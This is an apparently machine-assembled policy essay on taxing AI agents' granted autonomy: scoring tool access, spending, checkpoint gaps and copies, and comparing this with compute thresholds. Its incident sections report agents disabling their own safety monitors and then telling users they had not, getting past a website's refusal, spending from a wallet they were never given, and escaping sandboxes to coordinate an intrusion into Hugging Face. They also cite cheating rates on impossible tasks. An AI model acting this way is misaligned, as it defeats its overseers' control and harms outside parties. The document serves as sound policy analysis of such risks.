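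Charging by the hour would also tax slow and fast agents alike. In Marginal Revolution's *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* (2023), Slesinsky worries that language models reacting to one another faster than people can follow could cause something like a flash crash in a financial market. An agent that takes 10,000 actions an hour can do more damage in an hour than one that takes ten. The government could charge for actions between checkpoints instead, but then it would have to decide whether a single command that changes 10,000 records is one action or 10,000.

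### Copies

For concurrent instances, the tax counts the copies the deployer allows to run at once, as measured at the system that starts them. More copies can make the same mistake in more places, since identical copies are likely to share flaws. They can also ask more questions than their supervisors can answer. If 500 copies each ask a clerk one question an hour, she receives 4,000 questions in an eight-hour shift, but at a minute each she can answer only 480. Reid and colleagues report that AI safety researchers worry about oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene, and about populations of agents that replicate.

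Copying an agent multiplies its spending limit unless the copies share one limit. If 500 copies can each spend $1,000 a day, they can spend $500,000 a day in total, but only $1,000 if they all draw on a single $1,000 account. Cuneo and colleagues want companies to authorise an agent's total exposure and its concurrent actions together, and a tax return would have to include the same totals.

### Unused permissions, sub-agents and short-lived copies

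Deployers would object to paying for permissions their agents never use, but electricity pricing has a precedent. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff under which large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. The comparison is imperfect, because a utility spends money preparing to supply the contracted amount, while an idle permission costs nobody anything until something goes wrong. But an idle permission remains a risk for as long as it is held, so the fair charge is per day. A company that grants access for one afternoon would pay for one day. According to Eco, the AP2 standard already recommends the shortest expiry date that still lets the agent finish its task.

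Permissions that one agent passes to another are easier to miss. In two of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues examined, one sub-agent consults a person while others work without consulting anyone. An inspector who looked only at the user-facing part would record the system as supervised. The bill should therefore cover the whole group and use the gap between checkpoints for its least supervised member. A budget shared by all the members should appear only once.

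Cihon and colleagues describe AutoBuild, an AutoGen feature that can let an agent create an unlimited number of sub-agents. A tax based on the number of agents permitted would then have no maximum. A law could require deployers to set a cap and assign a high one by default to those who don't.

Even a complete list of copies and sub-agents leaves out agents that only rely on one another's work. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank of 17 agents, the trade-execution agent failed one test, and their system blocked six other agents that depended on it directly or indirectly, though none of the six had failed a test. Those agents were exposed to the trading agent's errors without needing any permission from it, so a tax on permissions would not count these connections.

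Short-lived copies cause a different problem, because they can make the time between checkpoints look too short. Suppose the retailer starts 10,000 copies a day and each lasts 30 seconds. Together they run for about 83 hours, the equivalent of three or four copies working around the clock. Hosting companies can measure this total, since Alibaba Cloud charges for partial hours by their actual length. But if every copy writes notes for its successor, the work can continue all day without a person while no copy is ever more than 30 seconds old. The clock should follow the task and keep running when a new copy takes over. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, offers one way to spot this, because it scores whether an agent starts afresh each time or carries memory forward.

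The last choice is whether to tax the peak or the average number of copies. The retailer that runs one copy for most of the year and 500 in the week after Christmas has an average of about 11. A tax on its annual peak would charge it for 500 copies every day, or 182,500 copy-days a year. A tax on each day's cap would charge it for 3,858, about 47 times less. If harm rises in proportion to the number of copies, the daily method is right, because the retailer's year is about as dangerous as running 11 copies every day. If large numbers of copies overwhelm the people watching them, the Christmas week is more dangerous than its share of copy-days suggests, and the rate per copy should be higher on days with more copies.

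### Three deployers and two formulas

The next step is to combine the four quantities, as in the example below, which uses invented numbers. Let E be the tool-access score, M the thousands of dollars an agent may spend per day, h the hours between checkpoints, and n the number of instances. One deployer runs a read-only chatbot, another runs a coding agent that can change a company's live systems, and a third runs an agent that buys supplies.

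| Deployer | E | M | h | n | Additive: E + 0.1M + h + n | Multiplicative: n × h × (E + 0.1M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only chatbot | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2,000 | about 2,000 | 20 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 200 |
| Purchasing agent | 1 | 50 | 24 | 1 | 31 | 144 |

At $1 a point per day, the chatbot's owner would owe about $2,000 a day under the additive formula and $20 under the multiplicative one. The coding agent's owner would owe $19 and $200, respectively. The two formulas rank the agents in opposite order, even though the permissions are the same.

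The formulas differ because they reflect different theories of risk. The additive formula adds one point for every extra copy, so another chatbot that can only read public pages raises the bill as much as another coding agent with access to live systems. In the multiplicative formula, the points a copy adds depend on its tools and on how long it goes unwatched, so an extra chatbot copy adds 0.01 points and an extra coding copy adds 40.

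The additive formula also adds hours to copies, which have no common unit, so the ranking depends on which unit of time the government uses. If it counted seconds instead of hours, the purchasing agent would have 86,407 points, the coding agent 36,009 and the chatbot 2,360, moving the chatbot from first place to last. Under the multiplicative formula, the same change would multiply every score by 3,600, and the government could restore the original bills by dividing the tax rate by 3,600.

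Multiplying an agent's spending limit by the time between checkpoints also gives the amount it can spend before anyone must look. The purchasing agent may spend $50,000 a day and goes 24 hours between checkpoints, so that amount is $50,000. If it had to stop every 12 hours, it could spend about $25,000 between checkpoints, and its score would halve.

But part of the multiplicative formula is a sum too, and the weight inside it is arbitrary. The 0.1 in front of M makes $10,000 of daily authority equal to one point of tool access. If the weight were 0.15, the purchasing agent would score 204 points and pass the coding agent's 200. A legislature writing such a formula would have to decide how many dollars of spending are as dangerous as the ability to change live code. Multiplication can also miss dangers. If E were zero, the tax on a million copies of a chatbot would be zero, even though a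 chatbot with no tools can still persuade people to do harm.

Existing methods for scoring agents mostly use averages. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on its autonomy, how reversible its actions are, how far damage could spread and how quickly its policy changes. Each institution chooses its own weights, and a weighted average of 2.5 or more triggers stricter controls. *MI9* gives equal weight to autonomy, adaptability and continuity of operation. An average can hide one high score among several low ones, so *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* averages up to twelve risk scores but also keeps the highest. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 averages only 1.17, but reviewers would still see the 3.

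Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply the agent's degree of autonomy by the possible impact of an error, then blend in the capped tool score. Under their method, the indexer with 60 tools scores 9.2 points, well below the 15.2 at which an agent leaves the lowest-risk tier.

OWASP's formula starts with the severity of a software flaw, scored from 0 to 10, and treats autonomy as making that flaw worse. Ten agent characteristics, including tools, memory and freedom to act without a human co-signature, determine how much of the gap between the flaw's score and 10 is added to the score. With default settings, an agent that has every characteristic in full adds 7.8 points to a flaw rated 2 but only about 1 point to a flaw rated 9. A tax based on this formula would therefore charge least for autonomy when the software is already most dangerous.

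A bank can use any of these scores to decide which agent to review first. A tax would charge the same number of dollars for each point, so each point has to represent the same amount of harm. OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 in its own scores is not the same size as the step from 9 to 10 in real damage or financial loss, and that users should not average scores across flaws. The three-point scales may have the same problem, since nobody has shown that a 3 is three times as harmful as a 1.

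### Setting the rate

The rate should equal the external cost of one more unit, as with the $20 charge on a tonne of coal. If the multiplicative formula were right, the government could simply find the expected damage to outsiders per point and charge that amount. A sixth coding agent would then raise a company's bill by 40 points' worth of damage, and more frequent checkpoints would lower the bill by the damage they avoided.

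Suppose all the agents in a country came to 10 million points on an average day and did $365 million of damage to outsiders in a year. That is $1 million a day, or 10 cents a point, so the coding agent's owner would owe $20 a day. No government knows either total. Even if one did, 10 cents would be an average, and an additional point might add much more or less damage than that. A year's records would also leave out any disaster that happens once in a century.

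The damage per point probably also varies a great deal. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, points out that a corrective tax is easy to design if every extra unit of activity does the same harm, whoever does it, but that many harms vary. Two coding agents with 200 points each would owe the same tax, even if one worked for a game studio and the other for a company that runs a power grid. Faivre and Cen accept that a uniform rate may be the second-best choice when the true cost varies from place to place. The government could add multipliers for hospitals and power companies, but each multiplier would need its own evidence.

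The right tax rate may be zero or negative for some uses. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that computing power may benefit people who don't pay for it, for instance because chip makers learn by producing and everyone later gets cheaper chips. The ideal tax on such an activity is negative, meaning a subsidy. Agents can have similar benefits, since one that repairs free software helps every company that uses it. But the argument is weaker against a tax on permissions, because an agent that needs a person's approval can still make the repairs. A tax on autonomy would reduce the benefit only to the extent that approval slows the work.

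*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* similarly objects to taxing calls to AI models, on the grounds that everyday use carries relatively little risk at the margin and that such a tax ignores training. The multiplicative formula is consistent with the point about risk for the chatbot, whose 2,000 copies together have a tenth of the coding agent's points, but not for the coding agent.

### When harm does not rise unit by unit

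Corrective taxes suit soot because each tonne of coal burned adds roughly the same amount of it. Catastrophic risk from AI agents may not grow so evenly. A thousand agents might pose no danger until one has the right mix of access, time and money, after which the damage could be unlimited.

Part of this objection fails because a tax depends on expected harm, which can rise smoothly even when the harm itself is all or nothing. If each of a million agents had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of starting a disaster in a given year, the total chance would be very close to one in a thousand, and twice as many agents would almost exactly double it.

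The objection is much stronger when the danger depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose 1,000 companies have the same score, but only one has connected its agent in a way that could start a disaster, and that agent adds $1 million a year of expected damage. A uniform tax at the average of $1,000 a company would charge the other 999 for harm they cannot cause. The dangerous company would pay only a thousandth of the damage it risks, and it probably would not change its setup to save $1,000. If the government could identify that company, it could charge it the full million and would hardly need to tax the others.

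There is also no ordinary way to estimate the probabilities. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh said that economic tools work well for marginal changes and risks that people can price, but badly for extinction, because nobody can specify the odds as an insurer would. He still wanted to keep cost–benefit analysis, because without it there would be no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

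The size of the loss is the easier half of the calculation. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. This gives a total that a country might spend on safety, but not a price for one agent or one hour.

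To convert the total into a price, someone would have to estimate how much one more point adds to the chance of catastrophe. For about 340 million Americans, a one-in-a-billion rise in the chance that everyone dies would cost $3.4 million at Jones's value of a life. A one-in-a-quadrillion rise would cost $3.40. Researchers can't distinguish those two probabilities through experiments or records of past incidents, so the same method could justify a tax high enough to close every AI company or one too small to notice.

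A government could instead base the tax rate on the cost of precautions. Suppose it wants coding agents to stop for a person every five hours instead of every ten. This would cut the score of the deployer in the example from 200 to 100. If the extra reviews cost $60 a day, any rate above 60 cents a point would make them cost less than the tax they save. The government could estimate that rate from wages and reviewing times, both of which companies know. However, the tax would no longer be based on harm, and somebody would still have to decide that five hours is safe enough.

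## Do loss-of-control incidents come from the permissions agents were given?

A tax on permissions can reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems only if permissions contribute to that risk. Apollo Research and the International AI Safety Report both argue that they do. Since early 2026, it has been possible to compare this argument with usage data from one large developer and with dozens of published incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved.

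### Why researchers look at how agents are deployed

Stix and colleagues add a third factor, deployment context, to the tools an agent can reach and its authority to use them. By this they mean a particular use in a particular setting. The armed forces might use one AI system to transcribe old documents for an archive and another to help choose targets, but a malfunction in the second could get people killed. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and the surroundings are so complex, with so little time to react, that one failure sets off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself.

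The three factors depend on one another. For example, permission to post on a social media site is useless to a system that can't reach the site. Permission to run any code is unusual because the person in charge may never learn what the code did.

Stix and colleagues would have preferred to work from what models can do, but researchers disagreed over which capabilities are dangerous, and the companies' thresholds weren't comparable. For AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was being able to do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's was substantially speeding up AI progress.

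The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar list of factors: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI deals with), access (the channels through which it can affect the world, such as the internet or cloud computing) and permissions (its authority to run code, make payments or open accounts). According to the report, even if a model has dangerous abilities and tendencies, the likelihood and severity of loss of control depend heavily on circumstances like these. The report credits the list to earlier research, so it may not be independent support for Stix and colleagues. It also warns that deployers face pressure to cut back on limits that slow them down or cost them money. A corrective tax would be meant to discourage them from doing so.

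Neither work measured how much a restriction reduces the danger. Stix and colleagues expect limits on tools and permissions to have a demonstrable effect, all else being equal, but they expect that effect to weaken. More capable systems might persuade people to grant more permissions, or get around the limits on their own. Agents at OpenAI got around limits on their own in the summer of 2026.

### How much freedom people give their agents

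Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers can follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link the calls to one another, so they saw individual actions without the jobs they belonged to.

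By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, a clear case of granted autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people learning to watch the agent and step in instead of approving every step. It acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

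Agents usually exercised only modest autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, and Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people let them use. This favors a tax, because it suggests that deployers' choices limit agents' autonomy more than the technology does, and a tax can influence those choices. It also means that agents' autonomy could rise a good deal without any new model.

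Anthropic had Claude score each API call from 1 to 10, once for the harm that would follow if the action went wrong and once for how independently the agent seemed to be working. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys (possibly security tests) | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
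| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The most autonomous agents were mostly doing routine work. Anthropic's five examples of high autonomy have an average risk score of 2.0, so a tax on autonomy alone would charge an agent running a routine system check far more than one moving chemicals. Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk.

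These scores are only a weak test of a tax on permissions. They record how independently an agent acted, whereas the tax would depend on what it was free to do. The risk score is one model's guess about one action, and nobody checked whether the calls led to harm. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as measurements.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the real figures are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, or about 8,000 in this sample. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex.

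The sample also covers only one developer's customers. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and long jobs weigh more than short ones because each call is counted separately. Anthropic left out any group of actions with too few customers or calls, so the published results would not show a single company using agents in some rare and dangerous way, even though one such company could be enough for a loss of control.

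Anthropic advises governments not to require a person's approval for every action an agent takes, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data do raise a problem for a tax that counts only approval checkpoints. Two programmers who auto-approve everything would owe the same tax even if one watched the agent work and the other left it unattended.

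No later edition of the study has appeared. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but mainly to find out how well people without coding experience can direct the agent.

### Sorting the incidents

The most careful audit of incidents, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), covers 22 cases from January 2025 to September 2026 for which a developer, evaluator or public body had published its own account. In 20 of them, an agent had an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. None is reported to have done damage on the scale that Stix and colleagues require for loss of control proper.

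An agent can do harm while staying within its permissions, by interpreting a permission too broadly, or by exceeding its permissions. It can also do harm during training or testing, when no deployer has granted it any permissions. This last category overlaps with the others, so it has its own column in the table.

| Incident | Limit on the agent | What the agent did | Who was using it |
|---|---|---|---|
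| Database deletion, 2025 | An instruction to change nothing | Stayed within its access | A customer |
| Operator's purchase, 2025 | Training to ask first | Stayed within its access | A customer |
| Security alerts switched off, October 2026 | An instruction about sending messages | Read the instruction too widely | OpenAI staff |
| Monitor removed, October 2026 | An instruction to copy a program's design | Read the instruction too widely | OpenAI staff |
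| Hospital data, June 2026 | The website's refusal | Went beyond its permissions | Nobody: training or testing |
| Cryptocurrency payment, June 2026 | Testers had supplied no wallet | Went beyond its permissions | Nobody: testing |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | Went beyond its permissions | Nobody: testing |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No internet access | Went beyond its permissions | Nobody: testing |

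### Harm within the permissions

A tax on permissions suits the first two cases best. The coding agent had write access to the live database, so the deletion was within its permissions, if those are defined by the limits actually enforced on it. If the tax had led the deployer to withdraw write access, the agent could not have carried out the deletion.

A corrective tax would do little here, because the people who gave the agents their access seem to have borne most of the loss themselves, as a retailer does when its agent issues wrong refunds.

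### Permissions read too widely

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent repairing software took an earlier instruction, not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. OpenAI found a second case on 6 October, in which an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not. In both cases the agent had considered in its reasoning whether to keep the safeguards.

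OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own safety monitors. The agents may have followed ordinary instructions too zealously, or they may tend to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem but might do little about the second. OpenAI has also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

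METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 44 cases in which earlier agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involved some deception as well as overreach, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase its logs.

In the October cases, a tax return listing the permissions people believed they had granted would have been wrong. OpenAI's staff would presumably have reported that the agents could edit code, but not that they could turn off their monitoring software. An inspector could discover this by asking whether the agent can change its own monitoring. None of the scoring formulas described earlier includes that question, but it would be easy to add, and a legislature could reasonably set a high charge for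 agents that have this ability.

### Action beyond the permissions

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports two clear examples from the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. In one, an agent got past a government website's refusal of its request and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, an agent in a test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its logged reasoning, the agent raised the question of permission, then treated the money as effectively abandoned because the wallet's details were public.

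The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in isolated virtual computers. It had not enabled internet access, and the agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. In July the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

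Nobody had authorised the agents to hack Hugging Face. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Bouke quotes their conclusion that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope".

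Formally, these agents had very little autonomy, since they had no internet access and few tools. A tax on tools would have charged almost nothing for them. The multiplicative formula might have done better, because the test ran tens of thousands of agents with little supervision. If 10,000 agents each had the chatbot's tool score of 0.1 and ran for a day without a checkpoint, they would total 24,000 points, or 120 times the coding agent's 200. But an official might well have given a sealed-off agent a tool score of zero, making the total zero.

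The agents' one permission that led outside was access to an internal service for installing software. That service could reach the internet for a narrow purpose, and the agents exploited flaws in it that OpenAI hadn't known about. This makes it hard to define a grant by what the systems enforce. If a grant includes everything the software would have failed to stop, it included the route through the flaws, and therefore the attack. By that reasoning an agent could never exceed its permissions, and nobody could know what they were until something went wrong. If a grant instead excludes everything the software was designed to stop, the amount of autonomy to tax is known in advance, but it was almost zero in the worst incident on record.

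The Australian case is harder to classify. OpenAI's agent reached the government's portal on 18 June, OpenAI noticed on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Bouke lists the openings as an open route to the internet, an exposed or shared credential, and permissions on a live system. Bouke also cites a news article headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". If the agent used access that the portal gave to anyone, the case belongs with the first group, although the portal's operator, not a deployer, granted the permission.

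### Agents that nobody had deployed

Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, the database deletion, happened in ordinary commercial use. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments from which agents reached public services. The UK government's AI Security Institute had an experience similar to OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, and these actions were more severe than it had anticipated.

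A tax that fell only on companies using agents in their business would have missed all 21 of these cases. A law could treat the developer as the deployer of its own models, since it chooses the tools, the running time and the number of copies in a test. But that would make safety research more expensive, because developers run some of these tests with weaker safeguards on purpose, to find out what a model could do before customers get it. Exempting tests would solve this problem but would also exempt the intrusion at Hugging Face.

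### Attempts, limits and time

These incidents had more in common than permissions. Six of Bouke's 22 involved tasks that agents could not complete by approved means, and in 13 the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents all had the same restrictions, so differences in their permissions can't explain this gap.

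Bouke's model separates the agent's part from the part that the limits play. At each attempt, the chance of an escape, meaning an effect outside the approved scope, is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the surroundings let it happen. In one experiment that Bouke cites, the agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so b was about 13%. In another, agents tried in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, which makes b a half. Restricting permissions mainly lowers b, and better training mainly lowers a. Halving either one halves the chance of escape, so a tighter permission can be worth having even if the agent behaves no better. This is the best theoretical support for the tax.

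In another experiment in Bouke's audit, *The Missing Boundary*, the rate of loss of control varied widely while the agents' tools stayed the same. Agents lost control in 55% of runs when their constraints were weakened and they had an opportunity to do harm. In the other three combinations of constraint and opportunity, the rates were 0%, 0% and 9%. In other high-risk settings, restoring the original constraint cut the rate from 62% to zero, although the agents could still have used the harmful tools. A tax based on enforced limits would have been the same before and after the constraint was restored.

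The model also gives a reason to tax the time between checkpoints. Let s be the chance that an attempt finishes the task properly, g the chance that the agent stops safely, and h the sum of e, s and g. If these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose e and s are both 1% and the agent never gives up. The chance of an escape is then 9% after ten attempts and 43% after a hundred, and it approaches 50% with more attempts. If the agent also had an 8% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the chance of an escape would never exceed 10%. In practice, these chances probably change as a task continues, but in Bouke's model more attempts can never lower the probability of an escape.

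Agents do sometimes stop, or try to. In one of the incidents, a Claude model in testing tried to abort its task, failed because of a faulty configuration, and then tried to give up seven more times. *ImpossibleBench* gives agents tasks they can pass only by cheating. On one group of these tasks, the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The tax described so far counts only fixed checkpoints, so it would give a deployer no credit for offering this option. The experiment suggests that deployers should offer it anyway, and that the tax should at least not discourage it.

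Running more copies also raises the risk. If each of the retailer's 500 copies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape, and the copies were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 39%. But identical copies with the same task and surroundings are unlikely to be independent, and without independence the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. In seven of the 22 incidents, agents also shared information through channels nobody had intended for them, which may change the odds in ways this calculation doesn't include.

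### What the records leave out

All of these incidents come from a selective record. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it published in October only in August or September, at least two months after they happened. In May, its agents made about 15,000 edits to a German wiki, using it as a message board. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, and OpenAI had known of the incident without disclosing it. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated such misbehaviour as a research question, for research publications. METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. METR's own catalogue is also selective. From more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it had judged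 to be cheating, METR took the 18 cases that looked most interesting.

The choice of sources affects which incidents are recorded. Bouke required a first-hand account from a developer, an evaluator or a public body, so tests by AI companies make up much of the list. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started from 3,754 records in two public collections based on media reports and kept 695 incidents that arose between agents and the people using or encountering them. That approach finds many more cases from everyday use, but only those that journalists noticed. Both methods can miss losses that companies don't disclose, since a company whose purchasing agent wastes $30,000 has no reason to report it.

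Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the number of agents that had the same permissions and caused no trouble. In 19 of Bouke's 22 cases, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. How strongly this counts against open routes depends on how common they are. If half of all comparable environments had one, those environments would have had incidents at about six times the rate of the others. If 95% had one, they would have had incidents at only a third of the rate of the others. Bouke found the same gap in the reports, which describe the attempt that succeeded but not how many the limits had blocked.

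No dataset yet relates an agent's permissions to the severity of the harm it caused. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses severity ratings for 1,498 incidents across ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. These ratings could supply the severity data for such a comparison, but the variables in the analysis don't describe how much the system could do alone. Also, only 314 of the incidents concern failures of the AI systems, while 567 concern malicious people.

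*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It assigns each incident one of four levels of autonomy, from an assistant to a fully autonomous agent, and records whether a real party suffered harm. Both entries are too coarse to base a tax on. The level reflects the most independent action the agent took in the incident, not the autonomy it was granted. Harm is recorded only as yes or no, so a $40 loss and a $40 million loss are recorded the same way. The registry also contains only failures, so it would include an agent that deleted a database but omit an identical agent that had read-only access and worked all year without trouble.

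## Does granted autonomy predict the risk better than training compute?

Since no dataset links agents' permissions to the harm the agents do, nobody can check directly whether a tax on granted autonomy would fall on the riskiest deployments. Regulators had the same difficulty when deciding which AI models to supervise, and most settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A government worried about loss of control could tax training compute instead. It would then charge developers for training large models and leave deployers free to grant their agents as much autonomy as they liked.

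### Why regulators count training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for compute. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from hardware records, and can estimate it before training starts because runs that cost millions of dollars are planned in advance. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of a run of 10^25 at about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its training,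 or even after its release.

Training compute is linked to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to come with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and rely on it more. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Errors build up across the steps. If each step had a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute would account for 53% of the variation in risk. With correlations of 0.8, it would account for 26%.

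The laws differ mainly in their training-compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required reports on models above 10^26 operations. California and New York also use 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

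All of these rules use compute as a threshold. Models above it get attention and models below it do not, but a developer's duties do not rise in proportion to compute. Heim and Koessler want to keep it that way, using compute as an "initial filter" and then basing the precautions a developer must take on tests of the model. They also propose that governments attach only light, provisional duties to a crude proxy and save the heavier ones for better measures. A high tax on compute would break that principle, since the amount owed would depend directly on the crude proxy.

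### What a compute threshold misses

Much of the criticism concerns what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none imposes any duty on inference, the running of a trained model. Capability now depends partly on inference. Ansari suggests that a model that would need 10^26 training operations to solve a problem in one attempt might need only 10^24 if it could make many attempts or reason for longer. A modest model can also become a powerful agent once somebody gives it tools, memory and a loop that keeps it working. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

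Changes made late in development also weaken the link. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements of this kind can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would still leave the extra compute out of the count, because it is small and developers repeat the process many times. A recital in the EU's law suggests counting it. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one and gains much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

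A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Algorithms become more efficient every year, so training with 10^25 operations produces a better model in 2026 than it did in 2023, and more companies can afford it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon cross the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and that the cutoff would burden smaller developers.

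Lowering the compute threshold would catch more models, but many of them would be harmless. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that small models are enough for several kinds of harmful campaign, and that a limit tight enough to stop these campaigns would disrupt speech transcription in call centres, research on protein structures and object recognition in self-driving cars. That evidence concerns people who misuse AI, so it bears only indirectly on loss of control. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is closer to the subject, argues that training thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored computer clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Developers could break the first condition by spreading a training run over many small clusters.

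Researchers had not settled this question by late 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: some who favour well-designed compute thresholds, some who would avoid them, and some who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) belongs to the third camp. It accepts that compute is measurable and outsiders can verify it, but says compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and adopt the model.

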